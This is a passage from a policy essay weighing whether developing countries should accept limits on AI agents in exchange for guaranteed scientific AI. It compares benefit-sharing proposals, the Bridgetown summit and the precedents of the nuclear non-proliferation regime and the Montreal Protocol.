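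Farm chatbots are harder to assess. A farmer describes a problem, such as holes in the maize leaves, and a general language model suggests a cause and a treatment. The farmer can also ask follow-up questions, which is an advantage over text messages. But weak performance in local languages does the most damage here, since a mistranslated pesticide dose could destroy a crop or poison someone. Good evidence that such chatbots raise yields or incomes seems scarce, and the Maharashtra result is a reason not to assume that more information changes what farmers do.

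A farm chatbot would become an agent if its developer let it order fertiliser or apply for a loan on the farmer's behalf, though most people would see this as a small improvement to the same service.

### What an exemption would keep legal

The following table classifies these tools, using the tests described earlier, and adds the automated laboratory.

| Tool | Kind | What the evidence shows | Would an exemption keep it legal? |
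| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye screening in India | Task-specific | Prevented blindness where follow-up care existed | Yes |
| X-ray reading for tuberculosis | Task-specific | Accurate enough for the WHO to recommend it | Yes |
| Monsoon forecasts | Task-specific | Predicted the 2025 dry spell; gains to farmers are estimates | Yes |
| AI Consult | General, not agentic | Better notes and plans; no clear effect on treatment failure | Probably, if health care counts and the model has no tools for acting |
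| Farm chatbot | General, not agentic | Little evidence on yields or incomes | Probably, on similar conditions |
| Automated laboratory | Agentic | More than ten times as much data in materials research | Only with a special licence |

The safest exemption would cover only the first three tools. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives some support for this. It considers task-specific systems easier to govern in high-stakes work and wants guardrails against inadvertent clinical use of general-purpose AI. Regulators already know how to approve a device that reads one kind of image.

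But general models are especially useful where specialists are scarce. A clinical officer in Nairobi may see a feverish baby, a skin infection and a man with high blood pressure in the same hour. Penda's decision trees worked well for the conditions they covered, but the clinic needed help with everything else. A rich hospital can send each patient to a different specialist and give each specialist a narrow tool. An exemption that left out general models would therefore suit health systems in rich countries better than those in poor countries.

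### Discovery and delivery

Scientific AI can help discover new products, such as drugs or seeds, or help deliver existing ones. Exempting it from limits on AI agents would protect much of the discovery work. AlphaFold, a task-specific system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over three million researchers use the results.

Several things must go right before a new drug cures anyone in a poor country. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug cures 90% of people who complete the treatment, but only 50% of sick people reach a clinic. The clinic correctly diagnoses 60% of those patients, 70% of those diagnosed find the drug in stock, and 80% of those who get it finish the course. The drug then cures about 15% of sick people (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8).

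If AI found a perfect drug, the share would rise to about 17%. If AI instead helped clinics diagnose 90% of their patients, it would rise to about 23%. Delivery matters most for diseases that doctors already know how to treat. But when no good treatment exists, the first number is close to zero, so better diagnosis achieves very little and discovery matters most.

Many people die of the second kind. About 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to research that Agweyu and colleagues cite. Delivery can also take years. Combination treatment for HIV was saving lives in rich countries by 1996, but most Africans who needed it had to wait until well into the 2000s, largely because of the price.

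In the Nairobi trial, clinicians in the two groups identified about 3,000 adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes but tested only about 5% of them. Software better at spotting people at risk would have made little difference until the clinics did more tests.

Farming has similar bottlenecks. Smallholders make up 84% of farming households but manage only 24% of cropland, according to the Panel. If AI helps breed a maize variety that survives drought, someone still has to test it in local soils, produce enough seed and sell it at a price these farmers can afford. Companies may also have little reason to develop the variety if the farmers who need it can't pay much, and an exemption that kept such research legal would not fund it.

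AI can also speed up the delivery of aid. Some relief agencies use forecasts of crop failure to send families cash before they run out of food. The Panel reports evidence from 12 countries that such early help improved diets and reduced the number of people who skipped meals or sold their belongings. The forecasting model is task-specific, and a system that sends payments automatically when the forecast crosses a fixed threshold should not count as an agent, because it follows a rule that people set. The payments still depend on someone having set money aside.

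When the July report came out, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" (United Nations). The South Centre made much the same point in Geneva a few days later.

### What poorer countries would lose without agents

Much of what AI might add to a poor economy lies outside health and farming. Agents could handle customers' orders, check tax returns, process applications for land titles, or write software for firms that can't hire programmers.

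No good estimate seems to exist of what agents in particular would add to output in developing countries. Forecasts for AI as a whole give a rough idea, but they vary enormously. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites these:

| Forecast | Effect of AI |
| --- | --- |
| Conservative | Less than 1% more productivity over ten years |
| Intermediate | 5% to 7% more output over ten years |
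| Economists' median for the United States | 1.2% more productivity a year by 2030 |
| Full automation | Output rises about tenfold, while wages fall sharply |

Most of the research behind such forecasts comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Poorer countries may gain less because more of their people work on farms or in street markets, where current AI can do less of the work. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. IMF economists found in 2025 that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. In Latin America, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization found that the jobs most exposed to generative AI belong mainly to urban, educated workers in the formal economy.

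For a rough estimate, suppose AI would raise output by 6% over ten years in a country with a $50 billion economy if the country used it as well as a rich one. If the country gets half of that gain, output rises by 3%. If two thirds of this smaller gain depends on agents that the limit would prevent, the country loses 2% of output, or $1 billion a year by the tenth year. With the conservative forecast, the same calculation gives a loss of under $170 million. Only the 6% and the conservative forecast come from the literature; the half and the two thirds are guesses. But even the lower figure is a lot of money for a country of that size, and an exemption for X-ray software would not make up for it.

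The real loss may be smaller. A limit on building more capable agents would leave today's agents in use, and most poor countries are far from making full use of them. The Nairobi clinics were still testing a 2024 model in mid-2025, and their main difficulty was getting clinicians to follow its advice. If a country adopts new models three or four years late, a two-year delay at the frontier may not affect it for some time.

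Countries sometimes adopt technology quickly. Many Africans got mobile phones without ever having a landline, and AI agents might spread in the same way because they need less training to use than most software. Progress at the frontier also tends to make older capabilities cheaper, which matters most to the poorest people. A long pause could slow that fall in prices.

Others would question whether this adoption is a gain. McNeil argues that since 2019 the UN has treated AI adoption as a condition of development, and that this deepens poorer countries' reliance on foreign companies. In the full-automation forecast, output grows tenfold but labour's share of it falls from about 60% towards zero. Most of the income would then go to the owners of the AI and the machines, few of whom live in developing countries.

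Agents in public administration could also harm people who have little chance to appeal. Wrongly cutting off food aid in a poor district does more damage than losing a parking permit in a rich city. Boechat reports that even in the OECD, only 39% of governments require a risk assessment before public bodies deploy AI. Poorer governments therefore can't simply copy working safeguards from elsewhere.

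Limits on AI agents would affect jobs differently in different countries. Millions of people in India and the Philippines work in call centres, outsourcing and software services, much of it for foreign clients, and more capable agents could do a large part of this work. A limit on agents might protect those export earnings for a few years. Countries with little of this industry have less to protect, and may hope that agents will let their firms sell services abroad for the first time.

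## Who has proposed trading access for restraint?

Several researchers have suggested giving countries a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Their plans usually restrict frontier AI as a whole rather than agents, and few specifically offer scientific AI. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants asked for both safety and access, but apparently did not make one depend on the other.

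### What richer countries could share

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, surveyed the options in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). The paper identifies three motives for benefit-sharing. One is to help poor countries grow faster. Another is to help them achieve technological self-determination, meaning they build and steer AI themselves instead of relying on foreign systems. Finally, governments with leading AI companies may share benefits to gain customers and allies, or to get other countries to adopt safety standards.

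These motives can conflict. A country that receives finished products it can't change may become more dependent on the supplier. Someone who cares about self-determination would call that a failure, but a government that wants influence might be pleased.

The report also describes three ways of sharing. Clare, Manning and Dennis give examples and assess each way in a summary with the same title.

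| Route | Examples | Advantage | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development resources | Shared compute, training, datasets | Countries can build their own AI | Could spread dangerous capabilities |
| Access to AI systems | Lower prices in poorer countries, export finance | Relatively easy to arrange | Needs safeguards against misuse |
| Money | A share of company profits, a global fund | Recipients choose how to spend it | Hard to set up, and may give them no say in AI development |

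A guarantee of scientific AI would mostly use the second route. The Group of 77 has mostly asked for things that belong to the other two, such as institutions, technology transfer and finance. A supplier could therefore honor the guarantee without meeting the group's main requests.

Money would be the most flexible benefit, but the amount could vary a lot from year to year. A company that promised to give away 10% of any annual profit above $100 billion would owe $5 billion on a profit of $150 billion, and nothing on a profit of $90 billion.

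GovAI's researchers also warn that sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, and prices for advanced models are falling. A government has little reason to give up anything for a model it can already download.

Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors who want to promote development start immediately with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for the UN's development goals. These applications could include a crop-disease program. Providing this help without conditions would benefit farmers, but it would leave donors with less to offer in exchange for limits on AI agents.

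### Making access conditional

The survey also discusses giving countries access to AI's benefits in exchange for complying with safety protocols. For example, a country might have to require safety tests for any frontier model trained on its territory before its universities could use subsidised compute. Nobody is training frontier models in most developing countries today, so those countries could easily accept this condition, but it would do little to slow AI down.

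Dennis and colleagues also mention that countries given access might, in return, support the governance frameworks that leading AI states favour. This is closer to the bargain examined here, which relies mainly on developing countries' political support.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe made the conditions more explicit in *Chips for Peace* (2024), a proposal for a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Its members would make three commitments:

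- to regulate frontier AI at home
- to share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out
- to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for instance with export controls on chips.

The benefits would partly compensate members for the burden of regulation. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

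A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining and might gain real benefits. But a country that refused could find it harder to buy chips, so the offer is partly a threat. Pakistan, which has warned against gatekeeping, would probably see such a coalition as gatekeeping unless it had helped write the rules.

Others have considered what the US government could offer in such a deal. It might give money, security guarantees, or monitored access to models one to three generations behind the best. It could also share narrow models, which are easier to evaluate than general ones, for uses such as health care. It could offer a rival such as China narrow defensive AI in exchange for a credible promise to stop certain high-risk development.

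That last trade has nearly the same form as the bargain, since one side would get narrow AI and the other would get restraint. But China has a frontier programme to slow down. Bangladesh has none, so it could offer only its political support and a promise not to become a haven for AI companies, and Washington would value these less than a Chinese slowdown.

This approach also distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Sharing benefits leaves the relationship between the two sides roughly unchanged, while sharing power gives the recipient real influence, for instance over when a company may deploy its best model. A state that gives up something important may insist on power. Free X-ray software is a benefit, while the role in safety standards that the South Centre wants is a share of power.

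*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-based proposal, is closer to what developing countries ask for. It combines the redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". This condition seems to limit what suppliers share more than it requires anything of recipients in return. A supplier might share a protein-structure model and train local staff to adapt it, but withhold a model that could help someone make a weapon. The framework also sets out what countries need in place before they can use what they receive.

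The non-proliferation part could still be contentious. If a safety body decided that the best open-weight models were dangerous, countries would lose the open general-purpose AI that many of them want, even if they had not agreed to the decision.

### Treaty drafts and calls for a ban

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making one international body the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits of the body's work equitably. Others could still develop narrow AI. (Dennis later led the GovAI report.)

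Like the bargain, this plan combines a restriction, protection for narrow AI and a reward for joining. But it would only keep narrow AI legal, and the shared benefits would come from the consortium's advanced systems. The proposal also does not address whether states would agree to it, which is the main question for the bargain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), has a more detailed draft. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and stop research that leads towards superintelligence.

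The treaty would let people keep using current, safe AI applications, so the Nairobi clinics could probably keep their tool, which runs on an existing model. The treaty's agency could also permit exceptions in fields it considers safe, including medical technology. This is a kind of scientific-AI exemption, but it depends on an official's approval. It would allow training a medical model without providing the means to use one.

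Campaigners make similar distinctions in less detail. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include American trade unions and the campaign group Pause AI, also calls for AI's benefits to be shared broadly. As quoted in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, it would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. It favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" but does not oblige anyone to supply them. It would also require a review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control, which would include some agents.

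The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed the most direct restriction on agents. Before the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, it urged governments to prohibit developing "long-term planning agents" until developers had proved them safe. These agents choose plans according to how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. The ban might cover an automated laboratory that planned months of malaria experiments, but it would not cover a program that read X-rays. The recommendation doesn't include an exchange between countries.

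### The Bridgetown summit

Mia Mottley of Barbados and the UN's António Guterres hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some online, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those expected included ministers from Norway and Finland, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Military AI was off the agenda, and one round table dealt with access, inclusion and languages.

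The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of compute.

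Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, probably the Finnish and Norwegian Call for Control. By then, 32 states and the European Commission backed the call, up from 20 countries in September. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded that appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

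States do not appear to have adopted the Call to Action as an agreement among themselves. Global Issues reported before the summit that the organisers planned only calls and pledges, not a negotiated outcome. The document is therefore best understood as an appeal from the summit, with even less weight than a General Assembly resolution.

Press accounts report no condition connecting the two parts, so a country could apparently ask for its share of the chips without endorsing human control of frontier models, or endorse human control without receiving any chips. The accounts also don't mention limits on agents or an exemption for scientific AI, though Guterres did name scientific discovery, health systems and hurricane forecasts as benefits he wanted AI to bring.

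At the summit, Guterres also asked UN member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and "support so that every country can put them into practice", as quoted by allAfrica. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

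As an example of what was missing, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. In Bridgetown, then, safety was largely something that poor countries needed more of, and getting it wouldn't require a sacrifice from their governments. A country may welcome help testing a health chatbot in its own languages, regardless of its view on a global limit on agents.

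The clearest conditions discussed at the summit applied to companies. Mottley agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she said. Like Macron with the Paris principles, she was using her country's position as a customer. She wanted sellers to accept rules in return for business, whereas O'Keefe's coalition would ask governments to accept rules in return for technology.

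Barbados is a tiny market, so a company could refuse its terms and barely notice unless larger countries joined in.

Guterres had already discussed access and safety together in Geneva in July, when his priorities for global checks on AI included what UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* calls "locked-in access" for developing countries. This comes close to a guarantee of access, but he was asking for both, not offering one in exchange for the other.

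### How the proposals compare

The table shows what each proposal would exchange, and how far it restricts agents or guarantees scientific AI.

| Proposal | What countries would get | What they would give | Restricts agents? | Guarantees scientific AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Compliance with safety protocols, in one version | Not specifically | No, but it recommends funding useful applications |
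| *Chips for Peace* | Benefits of safe frontier AI | Regulation at home and controls on outsiders | Only as part of frontier AI | No |
| American strategic offer | Money, security, older or narrow models | Support for a safety coalition, or a halt to risky development | Possibly | It could include narrow models |
| Adan and colleagues | Economic gains, technology and training | Safe handling of dangerous capabilities | Not specifically | Not specifically |
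| *MAGIC* | A share in the consortium's benefits | A moratorium on other advanced AI | Advanced ones | Keeps narrow AI legal |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Continued use of current AI | A cap on training and a halt to dangerous research | Indirectly | Allows exceptions, such as medicine |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Broadly shared benefits | A ban on superintelligence | Review of highly autonomous systems | No, though it favours controllable tools |
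| Centre for Future Generations | Not an exchange | Not an exchange | Yes | No |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Investment and shared compute | Nothing in return | No | No |

*MAGIC* and the treaty draft come closest to combining access with restraint, because they would restrict powerful AI while leaving room for narrow or medical systems. Neither guarantees that poor countries could use those systems. The Bridgetown appeal covers supply in more detail but includes no limit on agents in exchange. A negotiator could combine the treaty draft's cap and exceptions with Bridgetown's compute pools.

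Under that combination, governments would still have to decide how much to pay. O'Keefe wanted benefits to compensate for the burden of regulation, which is small in a country with no frontier developer. A developing country would mainly lose the work that future agents might have done for it. By the rough estimate given earlier, a country with a $50 billion economy could lose between nearly $170 million and $1 billion a year by the tenth year.

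Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI has a target of $3 billion for all developing countries. Three such economies would use up that sum in a year at the higher estimate, or about 18 at the lower one. The comparison is crude because the fund would pay for skills, data and computing power, which could return more than they cost. But it suggests that compensating countries for a limit strict enough to stop useful agents would take much more than anyone at the UN has requested.

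### The objection that conditions are leverage

Many people in developing countries would dislike such a trade. If a government needs medicines or chips, a rich country can demand concessions that the government would otherwise refuse. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main dangers of benefit-sharing, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that the United States could use benefit-sharing to reinforce its dominance. Competition with China makes this more likely, because each side wants recipients to choose its suppliers.

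The supplier country's leverage could also grow after the deal. Suppose a health ministry runs its tuberculosis screening on a foreign company's servers and lets its older screening programme lapse. Five years later, the supplier's government asks for support in an unrelated trade dispute. Refusing would put patients at risk, so the country has to make trade concessions in addition to the limits on agents it already accepted.

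Withholding useful tools would also punish people, such as tuberculosis patients, who did not decide how their government voted on AI agents. It is hard to justify denying a clinic a program because of that vote when the program already exists and costs almost nothing to copy.

The main reply is that unconditional promises often go unfunded. The Global Digital Compact included the idea of a Global Fund in September 2024. In February 2026 Guterres announced a $3 billion target for the fund, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (Daily Tribune, 2026). That is less than 50 cents per person in the developing world. In July he was still planning to urge the General Assembly to create the fund, L'Orient Today reported. It was still a proposal when he spoke in Bridgetown, five weeks before the end of his term.

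Similarly, only a handful of rich countries meet the target the UN General Assembly set in 1970 of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid. AI companies' staff can be vague about funding. An article in Tech Policy Press criticized an open letter, signed by executives and co-founders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, for demanding guardrails "without saying who pays for them".

A trade might work better than a gift because it gives the donor a reason to pay besides generosity. If American officials believed they needed African and Asian votes to pass a limit on agents, they could defend the spending to Congress as a safety measure.

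But a condition protects the recipient only if it can withdraw its side when the other fails to deliver. A country can't take back a General Assembly vote if the software updates and staff its hospitals need for years stop coming. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that poorer countries have often shared genetic resources with foreign scientists without receiving the resulting products, including those for pandemics. These countries lost out even though they had something valuable to trade, so the problem was not just that donors had promised gifts.

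The objection is therefore strongest when a supplier writes the terms alone and can change them later, and weaker when developing countries help write them and can suspend their commitments if the money stops. Negotiators could also leave cheap existing tools, such as X-ray software, out of the bargain and trade only expensive additions, such as compute and long-term funding. A country that refused would then lose the extra help but keep its clinics running.

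Larger developing countries could set some of the conditions themselves. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest India as a candidate, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India could demand both access to advanced systems and the means to build its own. If it also negotiated for poorer countries, it could get them better terms than they would get alone, though it would have its own AI industry to protect.

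## What did earlier exchanges of access for restraint deliver?

Earlier bargains of this kind have had very different results. Developing countries gave up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer in return for extra time and money, and they got both. Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. They received some of the technology, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Poorer countries shared viruses and expected vaccines in return. Their COVID-19 vaccines came late, and governments are still negotiating the terms for the next pandemic.

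### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

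Members that forgo nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty get two promises in return. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Neither article sets an amount or a deadline. A supplier can refuse a particular sale without clearly breaking the treaty, so members have argued for half a century about whether suppliers have kept the Article IV promise.

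The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*). Drawing on case studies of governments' decisions, Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* (2019) that offers of nuclear technology were an effective way to persuade governments to join. Japan, Indonesia and Egypt joined partly to get technology from Western suppliers.

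But governments had other reasons to promise not to build nuclear weapons. Many wanted their neighbours to make the same promise, and some were under pressure from a superpower. Most also gave up very little. Nepal was never going to build a bomb, whereas Sweden had spent years researching one and gave up a real option. Most developing countries, like Nepal, would give up little by promising not to build frontier AI, because they were not going to build it anyway.

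Offers of technology did not always secure lasting restraint. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union offered it power reactors, which the Soviets never delivered. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and only nine have it today. The treaty helped limit the spread, but so did alliances and the cost of a weapons programme.

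### How much nuclear aid countries received

The main aid scheme is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. The IAEA says the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. Much of the work is unrelated to electricity, such as helping hospitals treat cancer with radiation and helping farmers control insect pests by releasing sterilised males. The EU (2026) told the agency's board that health, food and safety were the largest areas of spending in 2025.

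The programme had €135.4 million available in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). That is about €900,000 for each country or territory, or roughly two euro cents for each person in the developing world. The central fund depends on voluntary contributions. The agency suggests a share for each member, and donors can give more for particular projects.

| Year | Members' payments to the fund | Extra donations | Total, including other income |
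| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | €65.6 million | €11.9 million | €78.9 million |
| 2019 | €81.5 million | €12.3 million | €95.1 million |
| 2020 | €80.7 million | €44.1 million | €129.1 million |
| 2021 | €85.3 million | €23.5 million | €110.0 million |
| 2024 | €91.2 million | €34.1 million | €135.4 million |

Payments to the fund have grown fairly steadily, but extra donations more than tripled in 2020 and then fell by almost half. A hospital can buy a radiotherapy machine with a one-off donation but can't count on such donations to pay its staff. In 2024, 111 members paid their full share of the fund, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The United States supplied about a quarter of the money.

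Developing countries are still dissatisfied. In June 2026 the G-77 and China (2026) acknowledged that members had paid 99.6% of the fund's target for 2025. But total new resources had fallen, and the group said the money was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". Meeting the target every year helps little if donors agree to a low one. Members were further behind on payments to the agency's regular budget, which also pays for inspections. According to the EU, nearly a third of their 2025 contributions were unpaid.

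The group also complained that equipment arrived late or was refused, and that experts from developing countries faced visa restrictions. It said that aid should not come with "any form of conditionality", and that nuclear security should not be a prerequisite for a project. It objected to conditions beyond the agency's own rules, and nearly all the group's members accept the NPT. But a supplier of scientific AI who kept adding security requirements would probably face the same complaint.

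The aid is also less of a reward for restraint than it appears, because countries outside the NPT can belong to the IAEA and receive its help. Governments founded the agency in 1957, before the treaty existed. India has never joined the NPT, yet its ambassador delivered one of the group's two statements in June.

### Whether nuclear aid spread the bomb

A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a weapon. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Political scientists have since studied whether India's case was an exception.

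*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

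Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's projects since 1972. They found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing reactor fuel and handling it after use. Their result doesn't show that help with cancer treatment or pest control had the same effect.

It is hard to tell from these studies whether aid leads governments to want a bomb, because a government that already secretly wants one has good reason to ask for reactors and training first. Researchers can allow for visible threats, such as a hostile neighbour, but not for a leader's private plans. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can also change the results.

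Other researchers disagree with the pessimists. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear electricity programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with such programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that reactors add to a country's technical ability, but argues that two political effects work against this:

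- Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors, purchases and scientists, so a secret weapons programme is easier to discover.
- Sanctions do more damage to a country that has a nuclear industry to lose.

Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. For example, a talented physicist might win a fellowship abroad and stay there.

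The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different things. Miller studied power programmes, Fuhrmann agreements of every kind, and Brown and Kaplow projects from one agency. The evidence gives little reason to worry about a radiotherapy unit and more reason to worry about fuel-cycle technology, though inspection and dependence on suppliers reduce that danger. The risk from training is the hardest to judge, and it may be greater with AI than with nuclear technology, since an engineer who learns to adapt a protein model acquires many of the skills needed to build an agent.

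### Disarmament and supplier controls

The five nuclear powers have only partly kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled old ones. But none of the five has given up its arsenal, and China is enlarging its own.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May and was the third in a row without an agreed outcome (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the immediate cause was apparently wording on Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on. The association blames all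 five nuclear powers for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament. IPS (2026) reports that the final draft had already weakened much of the language on their obligations.

Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, president of the 2026 NPT review conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Members still restated their general support for the treaty and did not leave it in protest. They benefit from their neighbours' restraint, whatever they think of the nuclear powers.

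States without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it beyond its original 25 years. They extended it indefinitely in return for political commitments, including further steps on disarmament, and so could no longer withhold a later renewal. In 2017, 122 states, most of them developing countries, voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

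Supplier controls are a second grievance. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 48 members agree on what they will sell and to whom, and most developing countries are not members. Since 1992 the group has required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. States that have already renounced nuclear weapons may reasonably object to suppliers adding conditions to their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

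In 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India from that requirement. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. It could now buy much of what other countries could buy only after giving up the bomb. If governments limited AI agents and later gave equal access to a large country that had refused the limit, the countries that had accepted it would feel much as those that gave up the bomb did.

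### The ozone treaty and its fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The first version required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these CFCs per person a year could wait ten years longer.

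China and India refused to join on these terms. Rich countries had done most of the damage, and hundreds of millions of Chinese and Indian families did not yet own a refrigerator. Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without China and India, which had about two billion people in 1990. If each person had used the 0.3 kilograms that the Protocol allowed, the two countries would have consumed 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world had used in 1986.

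In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. In an invented example, a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $500,000 of that anyway to replace worn-out machines. If the new coolant also costs $100,000 more a year and the fund covers two years, the factory receives $1.7 million. Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on the committee that approves projects, and neither group can outvote the other.

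The parties also made developing countries' duties depend on the help they received. A country that could not comply because the money or technology had not arrived could notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties then had to decide what to do and could not start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. Article IV of the NPT has no similar provision.

Countries that stayed out faced trade penalties. Members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990 and later stop selling CFCs to them. They also had to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, unless the outsider showed that it was meeting the limits. These penalties grew as the treaty gained members. An outside manufacturer that exported 100,000 refrigerators would lose 40,000 sales if members made up 40% of its foreign market, and 90,000 if they made up 90%.

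It is hard to say whether the trade penalties or the fund mattered more to China and India. The penalties were already in the 1987 text, and both countries stayed out until there was money, which suggests that the fund made the difference. Both had large home markets, so losing exports would have hurt them less than it would have hurt a country like South Korea, which joined in 1992. But the trade bans took effect only from 1990, so the pressure was rising just as the fund was set up.

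Rich countries largely kept their promise. The fund has approved more than $4 billion for projects since 1991, and donors agreed on a record $965 million for 2024–2026. They negotiate a new budget every three years, after experts estimate what compliance will cost. Technology was harder to get. Indian companies complained that foreign owners of the substitute chemicals asked very high prices or wanted control of any joint venture.

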